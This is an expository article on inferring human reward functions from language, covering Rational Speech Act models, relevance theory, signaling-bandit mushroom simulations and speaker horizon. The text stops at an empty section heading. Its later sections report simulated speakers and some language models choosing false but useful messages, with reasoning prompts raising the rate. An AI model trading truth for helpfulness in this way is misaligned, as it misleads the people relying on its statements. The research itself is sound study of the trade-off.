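# How far does an instruction reach? Mentioned features, the speaker's horizon and learning rewards from language

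## What does a request reveal about what the user wants?

Reward learning is the study of how a machine can work out what a person wants from evidence the person provides, such as choices, demonstrations, ratings or ordinary language. A machine that books travel or does the shopping needs a standard for comparing its options. People find it hard to write such a standard down in full, and much easier to say what they want on one occasion. But a single request usually leaves out much of what they care about, and a machine that must later choose among other options has to decide how far the request still applies.

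Suppose a user books flights through an automated agent. She prefers low fares and few stops. Each $100 of fare lowers a flight's score by 1 point, and each stop lowers it by 2. The agent shows her three nonstop flights at $300, $400 and $500, and she answers "the cheapest". It correctly books the $300 flight, and it also learns that cheaper is better. A month later it has to choose without her between a $200 flight with two stops and a $350 nonstop. It books the $200 flight because it is cheaper, but by her own standard that flight scores −6 and the nonstop −3.5. She had not mentioned stops because none of the first three flights had any, so her answer was neither false nor careless.

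The fare and the number of stops are *features*: properties of an option that can make it better or worse. The set of options available on one occasion is a *context*. A *reward function* is a rule that scores options by how much the person wants them, and research on requests mostly uses the simplest kind, a weighted sum:

R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

Here a is an option, φ(a) is the list of its feature values, and w is the list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. With fares in hundreds of dollars, the user's weights are (−1, −2), the two-stop flight has the features (2, 2), and the sum is −2 − 4 = −6. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form with eight flight features, including the carrier. A weighted sum cannot express a preference about one feature that depends on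 another, such as minding stops only on short trips. Most of the models below share this limitation.

### Why one choice fits many reward functions

Suppose the agent knows the weight on price and has to find p, the penalty for a stop. In the first context every flight has zero stops, so p drops out of the sum. The user picks the $300 flight whether p is positive, zero or negative, and her choice gives the agent no information about p. But the better flight in the later context depends on p. The two-stop flight scores −2 − 2p and the nonstop scores −3.5, so the nonstop is better whenever p is above 0.75.

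This problem arises throughout inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for it, following Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the field. A reward that is the same for every action makes any behaviour optimal. Rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so weights of (−2, −4) would lead the user to the same flights as (−1, −2). And the observed behaviour may be too uninformative to distinguish two rewards that really differ, as happened with the stops.

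The agent doesn't need to resolve all of this ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a learner that only needs to act well can use any reward function with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. If airlines ran only nonstop flights, "cheap is good" would always be enough. The ambiguity matters in other contexts, but seeing what the user does in them can also reduce it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) cites earlier work in which combining behaviour from several tasks left less ambiguity. If the agent had once seen the user choose a $400 nonstop over a $300 flight with one stop, it would have known that p is above 1, which is enough to get the later booking right.

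A single choice leaves even an ideal learner unsure what a user wants. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured this with simulated users who choose among three flights at a time and never make a mistake. Each flight has four features (departure time, duration, stops and cost), and there are 624 possible reward functions. The ideal learner starts with all 624 equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It correctly predicts 58% of the user's choices in new contexts after seeing one choice and 81% after seeing five, compared with a third for random guessing.

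People who played the assistant reached 47% after five rounds. The best of eight off-the-shelf language models, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%, and most of the others hardly improved after round one. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are dated, but the kind of error they made is still instructive. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report that models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a reasonable first guess. When real people took the user's part, the untrained models did well from the start, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to how predictable people's tastes in flights are, but the models didn't improve as they saw more of the particular person.

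Training helped. Qiu and colleagues trained some models on conversations in which the assistant always picked the right flight, and others on the ideal learner's guesses, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Gemma 2 9B ended at 76% accuracy when trained on the guesses and 61% when trained on the right answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, re-examined these Gemma models and found that the one trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the ideal learner 84% of the time, against 69% for the other. Its internal states also matched the ideal learner's beliefs about the user more closely. This fits the idea that models need to learn to keep considering several reward functions until the evidence distinguishes between them.

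### Acting on a request and learning from it

The flight agent used one utterance to do two things. It booked the flight the user described, which researchers call instruction following, and it inferred the user's weights, which is reward learning. An agent can do the first perfectly and the second badly. The user can check the booking immediately, but errors in the inferred weights show up only when the agent faces a new context.

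One common way to infer what a user wants from a request is to translate the words into an action, then apply inverse reinforcement learning as if the action were an observed choice. Lin and colleagues, who collected a dataset of people booking flights in their own words, show that this loses information in the wording. If a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight happens to be expensive, a learner that considers only the flight would guess that she likes JetBlue and perhaps high fares. But she could have said "the expensive flight". Her wording suggests that the carrier mattered to her, and it leaves open that she prefers low fares, other things being equal. Similarly, "the cheapest" and "the $300 one" can pick out the same flight, but only "the cheapest" hints at why the user wants it.

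*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *instructions*, which name an action to take, from *descriptions*, which give the value of a feature. Real requests often combine the two. For example, "the cheapest" identifies a flight and also suggests a weight on price. Lin and colleagues found many such mixtures in their data, including "one stop that is short".

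### The Rational Speech Act framework

A listener can infer a speaker's motive from their choice of words only because the speaker could have chosen other words. The philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of conversation on that idea in 1975, and the Rational Speech Act framework expresses it in probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its basic form as a chain of three modelled people. Sumers and colleagues illustrate the chain with Alice, who says "I ate some of the cookies". For a numerical example, suppose there are three cookies, Alice has eaten at least one, and she can say either "some" or "all".

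The *literal listener* knows what words mean and nothing else:

P_L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) · u(s)

Here s is a state of the world (how many cookies Alice ate), P(s) is the listener's prior belief in it, and u(s) is 1 if the utterance u is true in that state and 0 if it is false. "All" is true only of three cookies, but "some" is true of one, two or three, so a literal listener who hears "some" gives each number a probability of one third.

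The *speaker* picks words by their effect on that listener:

P_S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log P_L0(s | u) − C(u)])

C(u) is the effort an utterance takes, and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best one. If C(u) = 0 for every utterance and α = 1, the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the chance that the literal listener who hears it guesses correctly how many Alice ate. If Alice ate all three, the listener is certain to guess correctly after "all" and does so a third of the time after "some", so the speaker says "all" with probability 3/4 and "some" with probability 1/4. If Alice ate one or two, "some" is the speaker's only true option.

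The *pragmatic listener* runs the speaker model backwards:

P_L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) · P_S1(u | s)

When this listener hears "some", it weights one, two and three cookies in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1/4. The probability that Alice ate them all drops from 1/3 to 1/9, or to 1/57 with a more reliable speaker (α = 3). The listener now takes "some" to mean "some but not all", although the word's literal meaning hasn't changed.

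The same arithmetic works for words that pick out objects. In an example that Scontras and colleagues take from the framework's first paper, the options are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". A literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. A pragmatic listener gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. But if the listener already thought the circle was more than one and a half times as likely as the square, the circle remains more likely.

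What a listener can infer from an omission depends on the speaker's situation. An omission counts as evidence when the speaker had a reason to say the missing thing. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) modelled how listeners infer "not all" from "some" and predicted that the inference would vary with what the speaker knows. People's judgments in two experiments fitted the model well. If a speaker has seen only half the food on a plate, their saying "some" gives little evidence against "all".

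*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects to the chain because it finds no useful place for a literal listener in Grice's account, and it argues that a speaker who plans for such a listener is naive rather than pragmatic. The objection is fair if the chain is meant to describe how people reason, but it matters less if the chain is meant to give a machine a workable calculation. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves a more practical limit, which is that a standard pragmatic listener gives zero probability to any reading that the literal meaning excludes. If a user exaggerates by saying she would pay anything for a nonstop flight, the basic chain cannot infer that she has a price limit.

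To use the chain for reward learning, put the weights w in the place of the state of the world:

P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) · P(w)

The listener infers which weights would have led a speaker to say "the cheapest". When all three flights are nonstop, a user who hates stops and a user who doesn't mind them are equally likely to say it. The request therefore doesn't change the listener's belief about stops, provided that the listener's prior treats price and stops as independent. A listener that began with the ordinary expectation that travellers dislike stops would keep it, and would probably book the $350 nonstop. This assumes that the user was speaking about one booking. If she meant to guide many later ones, her not mentioning stops might be evidence about her preferences, and the listener would also have to infer how many choices she had in mind (her *horizon*).

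### Nine mushrooms

Flights have too many features for us to count every case. Sumers and colleagues use a smaller world in which a guide advises someone picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has one of three colours and one of three textures. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2; spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. The value of each of the nine mushrooms is the sum of its colour and texture values.

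| | Spotted (+1) | Solid (0) | Striped (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green (+2)** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Red (0)** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Blue (−2)** | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A context is a patch of three different mushrooms, and there are 84 possible patches. The picker takes one mushroom from each patch, and the choice doesn't affect later patches, so this is a contextual bandit problem. The best mushroom in the patch is worth 3 points in 28 of the patches, 2 in 21, 1 in 25, 0 in six and −1 in four. Always taking the best mushroom therefore earns 147 points over the 84 patches, or 1.75 per patch, which is the highest possible average. Picking at random averages zero.

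Only the guide knows the weights. The listener considers every whole-number weight from −2 to +2 for each of the six features, which makes 15,625 possible reward functions. A literal listener who hears the description "spotted is +1" discards every reward function that gives spotted a different weight, leaving 3,125. Each mushroom grows in only 28 of the 84 patches, so a literal listener who hears the instruction "take the spotted red one" takes that mushroom in 28 patches and picks at random in the other 56.

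The problem with the flights also arises with the mushrooms. Suppose the patch holds the three red mushrooms and the guide says "take the spotted red one". A listener who assumes the guide strictly prefers that mushroom to the other two can narrow the 15,625 possible reward functions to 3,750, but it learns only about texture. All 125 combinations of colour values are still possible, including the true one. If the listener remembers only that spotted is good, it will later choose a spotted blue mushroom, worth −1, over a striped green one, worth 1.

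## Why do speakers mention only what matters for the choice at hand?

The user who asked for "the cheapest" could truthfully have added that she dislikes stops, but saying so would have taken a little effort and would not have changed the booking. Theories of why people leave things out are mostly based on this comparison between effort and effect, but they require a definition of when a feature matters, and the obvious definitions conflict.

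### Three ways for a feature to matter

Suppose the $500 flight had one stop. The feature now *varies*, meaning that at least two options have different values of it. The user would still say "the cheapest", because the $300 flight scores −3 and the $500 flight scores −5 − p, where p is the penalty for a stop. The $500 flight could win only if a stop added more than 2 points for her.

A feature is *decision-relevant* in a context if its weight can change which option is best. To make this exact, hold every other weight at its true value and change only the weight of the feature in question. The feature is decision-relevant in context A if, for some weight that the listener considers possible,

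argmax_{a ∈ A} R(a, w′) ≠ argmax_{a ∈ A} R(a, w)

Here w is the true list of weights, w′ is the list with the one change, and argmax stands for the option or options with the highest score. Every decision-relevant feature varies across the options, because a feature with the same value in all of them adds the same amount to every score. But a feature can vary without being decision-relevant, as the stops do here. Whether a feature is decision-relevant also depends on which weights the listener considers possible. If the listener allows for passengers who love stops, the stops are decision-relevant.

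Both definitions ignore what the listener already knows. A third takes it into account: a feature is *worth learning about* if knowing its weight would raise the reward the listener can expect. The size of the improvement is the value of information:

VOI(k) = Σ_v P(w_k = v) · max_a E[R(a, w) | w_k = v] − max_a E[R(a, w)]

The sum runs over the possible values v of feature k's weight. For each value, the listener takes the option that would look best given that value. The last term is the reward the listener expects from the option that looks best now.

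A patch has a spotted green mushroom (worth 3), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). The listener knows nothing yet and considers every weight from −2 to +2 equally likely, so each mushroom has an expected value of 0. If the listener learned the weight of spotted, it would take the spotted mushroom when the weight was positive and another one when it was negative, for an average gain of (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/5 = 0.6. Spotted is therefore worth learning about, but it isn't decision-relevant, because even if spots were worth −2, the green mushroom would score 0 and still beat both blue ones. A guide who says "spotted is +1" is using the spots to point at a mushroom that is best because of its colour. So a listener can't conclude that a feature decided the choice just because the speaker mentioned it.

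If the listener already knew the colours, it would take the green mushroom anyway, and learning about spots would have no value. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, describe how the quality of an answer to a "why" question similarly depends on what the listener already knows. In their example, Alice explains her tan by saying that she has just been in Rome. This is a good explanation for Bob if he can assume that Rome was sunny, but a poor one if he knows that it rained there all week or has already heard about the trip.

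The value of information is an average over the answers the listener might get, but a speaker knows the actual answer. In a patch with a solid red mushroom (0), a striped green one (1) and a spotted blue one (−1), red is decision-relevant because a weight of +2 would make the red mushroom the best, and the value of learning about it is 0.6. But the true answer is "red is 0", which is what the listener expected on average, so hearing it doesn't help. A speaker therefore has to consider how each message would affect the listener's choice.

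### From Grice's maxims to decision problems

Grice's two maxims of quantity tell a speaker to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more, and his maxim of relation is "be relevant". These maxims leave open what an exchange requires. In 1986, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed that all of Grice's maxims reduce to one principle of relevance. *Relevance and Bidirectional OT* examines this claim with game theory. In Sperber and Wilson's theory, as summarized in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002), the relevance of an utterance increases with the number of true consequences a hearer can draw from it and decreases with the effort that takes.

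This explains why the user doesn't mention stops, but it gives no way to calculate how many consequences an utterance has or how much they count. Prashant Parikh in 2001 and Robert van Rooij in 2003 offered a measure that does. They defined the relevance of an utterance by how far it solves the hearer's *decision problem*, which consists of the actions she can take, her beliefs about the world and the payoff of each action in each state of the world. Benz and van Rooij (2007), in *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate*, give the utility value of learning a proposition C as the expected utility of the best action afterwards:

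UV(C) = max_a EU(a | C)

Subtracting the expected utility of the best action beforehand gives the gain from C.

In their example, Ann, a tourist in Amsterdam, asks Bob where she can buy Italian wine. The central station and the Bijenkorf, a department store, might each sell it, and Ann considers all four possibilities (both, only the station, only the Bijenkorf, or neither) equally likely. Finding wine is worth 1 to her, and without help she has a 1/2 chance of finding it at either place. If Bob says "at the central station", her chance of success there rises to 1, so his answer is worth 1/2. "At the central station and at the Bijenkorf" gives her more information but is also worth 1/2. If the longer answer takes even slightly more effort, Bob does better to give the short one. Ann therefore shouldn't conclude from the short answer that the Bijenkorf has no wine, although she would if she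 assumed that Bob was telling her everything he knew.

The measure is flawed because bad news can lower the utility value without affecting any decision. In a patch of three blue mushrooms, "blue is −2" lowers the listener's best expected reward from 0 to −2 but doesn't change which mushroom to take. Benz and van Rooij point out another problem, using a case from Grice. Ann is standing by her car and says that she is out of petrol, and Bob replies that there is a garage round the corner. Anyone would conclude that the garage has petrol. But if Ann assumes that Bob has said the most relevant true thing he could, she should conclude that it has none, because "the garage has petrol" would have been more relevant and he didn't say it.

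Benz and van Rooij solve this by working backwards from Ann's choice. Bob works out what Ann would believe if she took each possible answer literally, and what she would then do. From the answers he believes, he gives one that leads to the best outcome. Suppose that walking to the garage is worth 10 if it has petrol and −1 if it doesn't, that staying put is worth 0, and that Bob's remark will make Ann walk. A cooperative Bob who knew that the garage was closed wouldn't have made the remark, so Ann can infer that it has petrol. Franke's *Interpretation of Optimal Signals* (2007) derives the same idea within a more general theory of signalling, in which speaker and hearer take turns finding the best response to each other.

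Ann concludes that if Bob knows the best action, the action his answer leads her to take is at least as good as any other. By the same reasoning, an agent choosing among the three nonstop flights can conclude only that the $300 flight is at least as good as the other two, so it again learns nothing about stops from a request meant for one booking.

### Belief speakers, action speakers and combined speakers

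Bob's answer changes both what Ann believes and what she does, and a theory can treat either change as his goal. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) compares three modelled speakers that differ in this goal. Each chooses utterances with probability proportional to exp(β_S · U), where U is the speaker's utility and β_S sets how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance, as α did in the cookie example.

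The *belief speaker* wants the listener to have accurate beliefs about the weights w:

U_Belief(u | w) = log P_L(w | u)

This is the speaker of the basic Rational Speech Act chain, leaving aside the cost of speaking. The speaker's utility doesn't depend on the listener's options.

The other two speakers have to predict a choice. They assume that the listener works out the expected reward R_L of each option after hearing u, and then picks better-looking options more often:

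π_L(a | u, A) ∝ exp(β_L · R_L(a, u))

The *action speaker* finds the best option a* and tries to make the listener take it:

U_Action(u | A, a*) = log π_L(a* | u, A)

The *combined speaker* tries to maximize the reward that the listener will actually get, averaged over everything the listener might do:

U_Combined(u | A, w) = Σ_a π_L(a | u, A) · R(a, w)

The action speaker treats every option other than a* as equally bad, while the combined speaker prefers small mistakes to large ones. Sumers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a friend who is about to step into a busy street. The action speaker might say "Cross after that car passes!", while the combined speaker might say "Look both ways!" The second remark lets the friend notice cars that the speaker can't see, and it happens to help at the next street too. The belief speaker has no reason to prefer either remark to an equally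 informative one about a passing cloud.

Most experiments on pragmatic language can't distinguish these speakers, because they use reference games. In a reference game, the speaker helps the listener pick out one target object, and every other object is worth nothing. Knowing the state of the world is the same as knowing the target, so a speaker who makes the listener's beliefs more accurate also raises the listener's chance of choosing the target, and with it the expected reward. The first simulation by Sumers and colleagues was such a game, and all three speakers chose at random between the two true messages that fitted the target.

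Sumers and colleagues designed *signaling bandits* to distinguish between the speakers. The listener faces a contextual bandit problem like the mushroom patches, where every option has some value. The speaker sends one message, which can be false, giving the value of one feature. The simulated options were coloured shapes, but their values follow the mushroom table with circles in place of spots, so we can use the mushroom names for both.

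### What the simulated speakers said

In the second simulation, the speakers saw a patch of three options and sent a message for that patch alone. Sumers and colleagues measured how well the listener would do with the same message across all 84 patches. In the third simulation, the speakers chose a message as if the listener could pick from all nine options at once, but the listener still faced patches of three.

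| Speaker | Options in view | True messages | Best option taken | Reward in the present patch | Reward across all patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 3 or 9 | 100% | 50% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 3 | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 3 | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| Action | 9 | 44% | 57% | n/a | 0.748 |
| Combined | 9 | 53% | 63% | n/a | 0.949 |

With three options in view, the action and combined speakers earned more than twice as much in the present patch as the belief speaker, partly because they left out irrelevant features. Neither mentioned green in a patch without green mushrooms. They had no rule against irrelevant remarks, but they left green out because mentioning it couldn't change what the listener would do.

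Speakers also exaggerated to guide the listener's choice. With the three red mushrooms in the patch, if the speaker truthfully says that spotted is +1, the simulated listener takes the spotted one 91% of the time and earns 0.86 on average. If the speaker says that spotted is +2, the listener takes it 99.5% of the time and earns 0.99. The simulated listener chooses more reliably when the options seem further apart in value, so the speaker has a reason to exaggerate the difference. But the exaggeration also makes later mistakes more likely, such as taking a spotted blue mushroom over a striped green one.

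The combined speaker led the listener to the best option slightly less often than the action speaker but earned more reward. In one patch where a red circle was best, the action speaker got the listener to take it 74% of the time, for an average reward of 0.456. The combined speaker did so 63% of the time but averaged 0.482, because it steered the listener away from a blue square.

The belief speaker is always truthful but scores only 0.539, while the best possible average is 1.75. It picks one of six true messages at random because, with the listener's uniform prior, each improves the listener's beliefs equally. But the listener earns an average of 1.28 per patch after hearing "green is +2" and 0.96 after "blue is −2", and nothing after "red is 0" or "solid is 0".

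This weakens the comparison in the last column. When speakers always choose their best message (β_S approaching infinity), the action speaker with three options in view earns 0.690 across all patches and the combined speaker earns 0.710. Both beat the belief speaker, although more than half their messages are still false. So speaking for the present patch isn't always worse for later patches than telling a random truth. The drop from the present patch to the others is better supported. For the same combined speaker, it is from 1.67 to 0.710.

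Showing the speakers all nine options reduces that problem, particularly for the combined speaker. The action speaker focuses on the single best option and sends messages that favour it, such as "circles are +2", which help little when a patch has no green circle. The combined speaker tends to report the extreme colour values, which matter in most patches. When perfectly reliable, it always says "green is +2", which is true and earns 1.28 across all patches. It tells the truth because its message has to work for many options at once, not because Sumers and colleagues gave it an extra motive for honesty.

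The simulations are limited because there is only one message, and the listener always takes it literally and never considers why the speaker chose it. They also use a choice among nine options to represent a series of choices among three. A speaker who knew the listener would visit many patches would average over them, and might weigh the features differently.

### Would a helpful speaker say something false?

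Two thirds of the short-sighted speakers' messages were false, and the obvious objection is that people don't talk like this. Grice's maxim of quality is not to say what one believes to be false, and Benz and van Rooij consider an answer's usefulness only if the answer is true. Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, deny that any such rule governs what a speaker literally says. They argue that hearers expect relevance, and that loose and figurative speech satisfies this expectation as well as literal speech does. For example, someone who says "I'll be ready in a second" doesn't mislead anybody, even though the statement is literally false.

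Van der Henst and colleagues tested this by asking strangers in France for the time. If everyone answered to the minute, about 20% of answers would end in a multiple of five. The excess over 20% therefore gives an estimate of how many people round:

share who round = (share of answers that are multiples of five − 20%) / 80%

Among male science students at a Paris university, 97% of those with analogue watches and 57% of those with digital watches rounded the time. The analogue group may have rounded out of laziness, since an analogue dial is easier to read to the nearest five minutes. Rounding took the digital group an extra step, so Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that these students were sparing the listener effort.

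People who were asked for the time rounded it less often when precision would help the listener. At a shopping centre in Lille, 94% rounded when the experimenter just asked for the time, and 49% when he held up a watch and said that it was going wrong. In the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris, the experimenters mentioned an appointment. Of the people who answered with a time 16 to 30 minutes before the appointment, 97% rounded, against 75% of those who answered with a time less than 15 minutes before it. Only the listener's decision problem had changed, since a two-minute error rarely matters with twenty minutes left but may matter with four.

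This is good evidence that speakers think about what the listener will do with an answer, even in a few seconds with a stranger. It is weaker evidence that they will say false things. "It's ten past three" can easily mean "about ten past three", which is true at 3:08. People who round also don't expect the listener to form a false belief that matters. Telling a mushroom picker that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1 is different, and the picker may well use the number again.

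Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested people in a signaling bandit, where truth and usefulness can come apart. Participants played a tour guide advising tourists who were about to pick a mushroom. If the patch has a spotted red mushroom as its best option and no green ones, "spots are +1" is true and useful, "spots are +2" is false and useful, and "green is +2" is true and useless. The model gives the speaker both motives:

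U(u | w, A) = λ · U_R(u | w, A) + (1 − λ) · U_T(u | w) − C(u)

U_R is the combined speaker's utility, the reward the listener can expect. U_T is +1 for a true message and −1 for a false one, and C is the cost of the message. λ sets the balance between truth and usefulness, from 0 (only truth matters) to 1 (only usefulness matters). The simulated combined speaker has λ = 1, so it incurs no penalty for falsehood itself.

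In the first experiment, participants chose freely among 30 messages (six features with five possible values each), and in the second they decided whether to endorse particular messages. Each experiment had one condition that favoured truthfulness, one that favoured relevance and one that favoured neither. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a code version of the model, records the fitted values of λ. These values are easier to interpret as the extra reward that would justify a false message. Replacing a true message with a false one lowers U_T by 2, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the listener's expected reward by more than 2(1 − λ)/λ points.

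| Condition | λ, free choice | Gain needed for a falsehood | λ, endorsement | Gain needed for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours truth | 0.35 | 3.7 | 0.15 | 11.3 |
| Favours neither | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Favours relevance | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

With λ = 0.55, a speaker wouldn't prefer to exaggerate the value of spots in the all-red patch, because doing so gains the listener only 0.13 points. The gain is larger in a patch with a solid green mushroom (2), a striped green one (1) and a spotted red one (1). There, the most useful true message is "green is +2", which leaves the listener guessing between the two green mushrooms and earns 1.5 points on average. The false message "solid is +2" earns almost 2. In the free-choice experiment, that gain of about half a point is enough for a speaker to prefer the false message in the condition that favours relevance, but not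 in the other conditions. In the endorsement experiment's truth-favouring condition, a false message would have to gain the listener 11.3 points before the speaker preferred it, yet the best and worst mushrooms are only 6 points apart. Because the model's speakers choose with some randomness, they can still send a false message when its gain is below the threshold, or a true one when it is above.

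Sumers and colleagues conclude that people pursue both truth and usefulness, and that when the two conflict, people trade them off by degrees instead of always putting one first. This answers much of the objection, because most useful messages have a true version that is nearly as good. A speaker who is even moderately averse to falsehood will therefore usually tell the truth, and still choose which truth to tell by its relevance. However, the relative weight of the two goals, λ, wasn't fixed across the experiments. In the condition that favoured neither goal, it was 0.55 in one task and 0.75 in the other, and it varied much more between conditions than between tasks.

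The game may also exaggerate how tempting it is to say false things in ordinary life, because the guide can talk only about the values of features. A real guide who cared about one patch could say "take the solid green one", which would lead the picker to the best mushroom without a false claim about what solid is worth.

People in the first experiment seem to have preferred to say what was good, a pattern the main model failed to explain. Linglib's version therefore includes an optional extra penalty for messages with negative values. A guide with this preference might not mention blue even when it is relevant to the decision, and a listener who assumed that speakers mention everything that matters would wrongly conclude that blue was irrelevant.

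### Language models as speakers

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) put seven language models in the tour guide's place, with the same 30 messages, and fitted λ to their answers. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

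Two of the models were available both before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The training made both models more truthful and more helpful. Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered also made them more helpful, but most of them said more false things, and a larger share of those falsehoods were useful. For four of the seven models, there was extremely strong evidence that λ had risen. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were the exceptions in this experiment, as they were always truthful and generally helpful.

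In later experiments, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo responded to the conversation's framing and the listener's options much as people do. In settings more realistic than the mushroom game, the models prioritized honesty, though a prompt encouraging helpfulness could still shift that priority.

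## How does the number of choices ahead change what a speaker should say?

A guide who accompanies a mushroom picker to a single patch only has to help the picker choose well once. If the picker will go on to nine more patches alone, the guide's remark also has to help in places neither of them has seen. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues represent this difference with the horizon H, the number of choices the speaker wants an utterance to guide, including the present one. H is low when the speaker supervises the listener closely and high when the listener will mostly act alone.

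### Present utility and future utility

The speaker knows the true weights w and the patch s in front of the listener. The *present utility* of an utterance u, written U_Present(u | s, w), is the reward the listener can expect in that patch, which is what the combined speaker of Sumers and colleagues tries to maximize. The *future utility* is the same quantity averaged over all the patches the listener might meet:

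U_Future(u | w) = Σ_{s ∈ S} U_Present(u | s, w) · P(s)

P(s) is the probability of meeting patch s, which is 1/84 for every patch in the mushroom world. A speaker with horizon H combines the two:

U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) · U_Present + (1 − 1/H) · U_Future

This is the average reward per choice when the listener makes one choice in the known patch and H − 1 choices in patches drawn at random. With H = 1, only the known patch counts. With H = 10, it counts for a tenth of the average, and as H grows without limit, the speaker comes to ignore it.

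*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier version of the model that uses the total reward, U_Present + (H − 1) · U_Future. The total and the average rank messages in the same order. But the modelled speaker chooses more reliably when the utilities are further apart, so a speaker using the total makes fewer mistakes as the horizon grows, as if taking more care over advice that will be used more. Neither version deducts anything for the effort of speaking. If one did, using the total would also justify more effort at longer horizons.

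The speaker plans for the literal listener, who follows an instruction where possible and otherwise picks at random. After a description, this listener takes each mushroom with probability proportional to exp(3 × its expected reward). The listener is therefore about 20 times as likely to take a mushroom that looks one point better than another, and about 400 times as likely to take one that looks two points better. The speaker can choose from nine instructions and 30 descriptions, and the descriptions can be false.

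### Five messages for one patch

Suppose the patch holds a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). This example is constructed, and its numbers come from the formulas above, not the published simulations. The last four columns show the combined utility at each horizon, with the best message in bold.

| Message | Present | Future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
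|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | **0.81** | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | **0.84** | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | **1.08** |

To see where these numbers come from, take "blue is −2" with H = 4. In this patch, the listener expects 0 from each red mushroom and −2 from the blue one. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for each red mushroom and exp(−6) = 0.0025 for the blue one. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.4994, 0.4994 and 0.0012, so

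U_Present = 0.4994 · 1 + 0.4994 · 0 + 0.0012 · (−3) = 0.496

For the future utility, we can group the 84 patches by how many blue mushrooms they contain.

| Blue mushrooms in the patch | Number of patches | Average reward after "blue is −2" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 45 | 0.996 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 1 | −2.000 |

The listener almost always avoids blue when it can, and the six other mushrooms are worth 1 on average. Adding up the rewards and dividing by 84 gives U_Future = 0.959. The combined utility is then

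U = 0.496/4 + (3/4) · 0.959 = 0.124 + 0.719 = 0.843

The instruction is best for a single choice (H = 1), but only by a small margin. A speaker who picks almost perfectly (β_S = 10) gives it about half the time and says "spotted is +2", the exaggeration, 44% of the time. The exaggeration is best at H = 2, "blue is −2" at H = 3 and 4, and "green is +2" from H = 5 onwards. None of the other 34 messages does better at any of these horizons.

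There are no green mushrooms in the patch, so a picker who hears "green is +2" chooses at random and can expect 1.67 fewer points than after the instruction, but about 1.03 more in each later patch. Over ten patches, the expected total is 10.8 points after "green is +2" and 3.25 after the instruction. A speaker with a long horizon therefore has a good reason to mention a feature that is irrelevant to the current choice. The speaker in Sumers and colleagues' own example follows the same progression, from the spotted red mushroom to the value of blue and finally to the value of green.

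People probably wouldn't favor the exaggeration at H = 2. It beats the best true message, "blue is −2", by only 0.09 points per choice. In most conditions of the tour-guide experiments, people seem to need a much larger gain before they prefer a falsehood. The people Sumers and colleagues asked to give advice in this mushroom world almost always chose true descriptions.

### Instructions and descriptions across all 84 patches

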